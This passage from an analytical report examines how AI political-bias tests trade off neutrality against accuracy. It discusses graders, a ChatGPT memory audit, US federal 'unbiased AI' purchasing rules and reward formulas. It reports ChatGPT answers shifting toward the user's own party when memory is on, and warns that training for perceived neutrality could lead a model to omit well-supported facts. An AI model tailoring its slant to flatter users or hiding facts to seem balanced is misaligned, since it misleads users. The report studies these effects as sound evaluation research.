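| Evasive | Says scientists are still debating | Says scientists are still debating | Yes | No |

A grader that looks for similarly strong evidence on both sides could fail the honest model and pass the other two. The honest model should get full marks, because even-handedness requires the same willingness, tone, care and standard of proof on both sides, but not the same conclusion. The same rule applies to accurate answers that are unwelcome to the left. A model that finds strong evidence that unemployment fell under President Reagan, and none that it rose, is also even-handed.

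Requests for advocacy are harder to score, because an honest essay blaming natural causes for global warming will be weaker than one blaming human activity. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that models assigned to argue one side of a political question sometimes abandon the role when they check the facts. A model that does this would probably fail an even-handedness test but might pass an accuracy test.

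Lopsided pairs also limit how high an honest model can score. If 3% of the 1,350 pairs, about 40, had lopsided facts and the grader required similar evidence in both answers, an honest model could score at most 97%. A score of 99%, or about 14 failures, would mean that the test contained few lopsided pairs, that the grader made allowances for them, or that the model had made its answers more alike than the evidence justified. Anthropic has published its dataset, so outsiders can count the lopsided pairs. Until someone does, a developer should be wary of training for the last few percentage points.

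Test designers can avoid the problem by making the facts equal. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, so a difference in the legal analysis can't reflect a difference in the facts. All seven models tested were less even-handed on these pairs than on control pairs. This method works well for invented scenarios, but test designers can't make the evidence on the cause of global warming equal for both sides without falsifying it.

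### Slant as users see it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests use AI graders, but ordinary users can also judge whether an answer leans to one side. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought the answers leaned left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users saw less slant.

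Agreement between the parties makes this result more convincing than complaints from one side. But users can perceive slant in an accurate answer. A Democrat and a Republican may both call the direct answer about warming left-leaning, because both know which party's policies it helps. If a developer trained a model to reduce perceived slant on that question, the model might learn to leave out the cause of warming, as it could under maximum equal approval.

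Slant can also depend on who is asking. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports an audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 American users in states with competitive Senate races. It took place in the last four days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent the same questions from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not given the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

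With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers also compared pairs of answers. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without memory, or only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended outright how to vote in just 2 of 576 answers. The differences in slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources.

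These results are preliminary, and the judges rated slant rather than accuracy. Users who asked how tariffs affected the country could have received different sets of true facts. Each answer might pass a fact-check, and a neutrality test run without memory would miss the difference between them. Anthropic acknowledges that its own test covers only single answers to short prompts.

### The US federal purchasing rule

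The US government requires the language models it buys to be both truthful and neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. When Anthropic published its even-handedness test that November, Fortune (2025) connected the announcement with the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI". In December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how agencies should apply the order.

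The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

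Every vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about:

- steps in pre-training or post-training (the stage that includes tuning on ratings) that affect how factual the answers are
- standing instructions to the model, especially for questions on which reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
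- the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts

Vought's list doesn't mention rater guidelines, how raters' votes are counted, or reward models. An agency could still ask for the guidelines, because they affect how factual a model's answers are. Without them, the agency would learn how a model scored on a bias test but not whose judgement decided the answers to disputed questions.

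The memorandum has no rule for cases where the two principles conflict. The closest it comes is a footnote in which Vought says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. In the Manifund funding proposal *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock object that the executive order itself requires both goals without specifying how to measure or reconcile them.

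On a plain reading, the principles don't conflict over warming, because stating a well-supported fact isn't an ideological judgement. But an official who regards climate science as dogma would read them as forbidding the direct answer. The exception for judgements that users can readily see might help a developer here. The developer could publish its list of settled claims with the evidence for each, then argue that it had hidden no judgement from users.

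Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. On May 8, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a clause for the department's AI contracts, except those for managing and operating its sites. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and confirm every year that their systems still comply. If a contractor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

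The clause defines neutrality more broadly than Vought did. A model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The belief that recent warming is natural is a viewpoint, and any accurate answer puts it at a disadvantage. Contractors must also run accuracy benchmarks, so on a strict reading the direct answer could pass the accuracy test and fail the neutrality test. The clause doesn't specify which result would count. Vought's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

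### Scoring accuracy and neutrality separately

Scoring each answer separately for accuracy and neutrality can expose conflicts between the two. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, took a similar approach to questions about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave three models passages that included a party's position on an issue and asked what the position was. Three smaller AI judges then scored every answer for faithfulness to the passage, impartiality of language, and calibration, meaning whether the answer sounded as certain as the evidence allowed.

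On the German questions, the models averaged 98% for impartiality but only 85% for calibration. Their overall score was 97% when the evidence was clear. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made it vague, and 80% when they added a passage that contradicted it. A model can use impartial language almost all the time and still be too confident when the evidence is weak, so a neutrality test alone would have missed most of these failures.

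Neutral wording sometimes made answers less accurate. The models tended to tone down the parties' rhetoric, most noticeably for two parties far from the political centre, the AfD on the right and Die Linke on the left. This would have made these parties seem milder to readers than they are.

An answer can be faithful to a passage and still be false, however. In one condition, Peters and colleagues replaced a party's position with an opponent's, so a faithful answer was wrong about the real party. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. An AI judge scores summaries of legislative debates separately for factual alignment and political neutrality, but a summary counts as factually aligned if it adds nothing to the transcript. A summary that accurately repeated a politician's false claim would pass. Neither design tests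 whether a model gets settled claims right.

Rozado and Tetlock's proposal comes closer, because it measures how well a model handles evidence and recalls facts. They combine two scores:

ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

Viewpoint preference is the model's tendency to describe one side more favourably. Epistemic integrity runs from 0 to 1 and covers factual recall, forecasting, fair testing of hypotheses, and accurate description of each side's views. A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.4 and an integrity score of 0.9 has a bias of 0.04. If its integrity score were 0.5, its bias would be 0.20. A model may favour one side because the evidence does, and the measure is meant to count only the rest of the preference as bias.

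An average integrity score could hide the errors that matter most here. A model that was right about nearly everything but wrong about global warming would score close to 1, and the formula would reduce its measured bias almost to zero. A developer could avoid this by calculating integrity only on settled claims that people dispute politically.

Rozado and Tetlock have tested part of their plan on 30 models. In their "turnabout tests", a model judges the same kind of evidence twice, with the political cues reversed, and should apply the same standard both times. When the only cue was the politics of the person behind a mathematical proof, a piece of code or a CV, the models leaned slightly left on average, and more capable models leaned less. When the evidence itself had a political context, such as data on whether a policy had worked, the models leaned further left, and more capable models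 didn't lean less. Prompting the models to be rigorous or to ignore political cues reduced the lean but didn't remove it. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger AI grader will judge political evidence fairly.

To train a model on separate scores, a developer usually has to combine them into one reward. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a reward that multiplies a score for balanced framing by a score for helpfulness, so an unhelpful answer gets zero however balanced it is. Training one small model with this reward and a second reward for helpfulness alone raised its score for consistent framing across political pairs from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Neither score measures accuracy, but a developer could protect accuracy in the same way by multiplying the reward by an accuracy score.

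Suppose a developer turned OpenAI's five axes into pass-or-fail neutrality checks, and the grader wrongly failed the direct answer about warming for asymmetric coverage. If accuracy were a sixth check, the direct and debated answers would each fail one check and tie, as they could under the equally weighted rubric for the same question. If the developer instead multiplied accuracy (1 or 0) by the share of neutrality checks passed, the direct answer would score 0.8 and the debated one 0, and neutrality would affect the ranking only among accurate answers.

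The accuracy check needs a gold label. Multiplication makes a mistaken label more harmful, because every answer that contradicts it gets zero reward. The developer should therefore use this reward only for settled claims.
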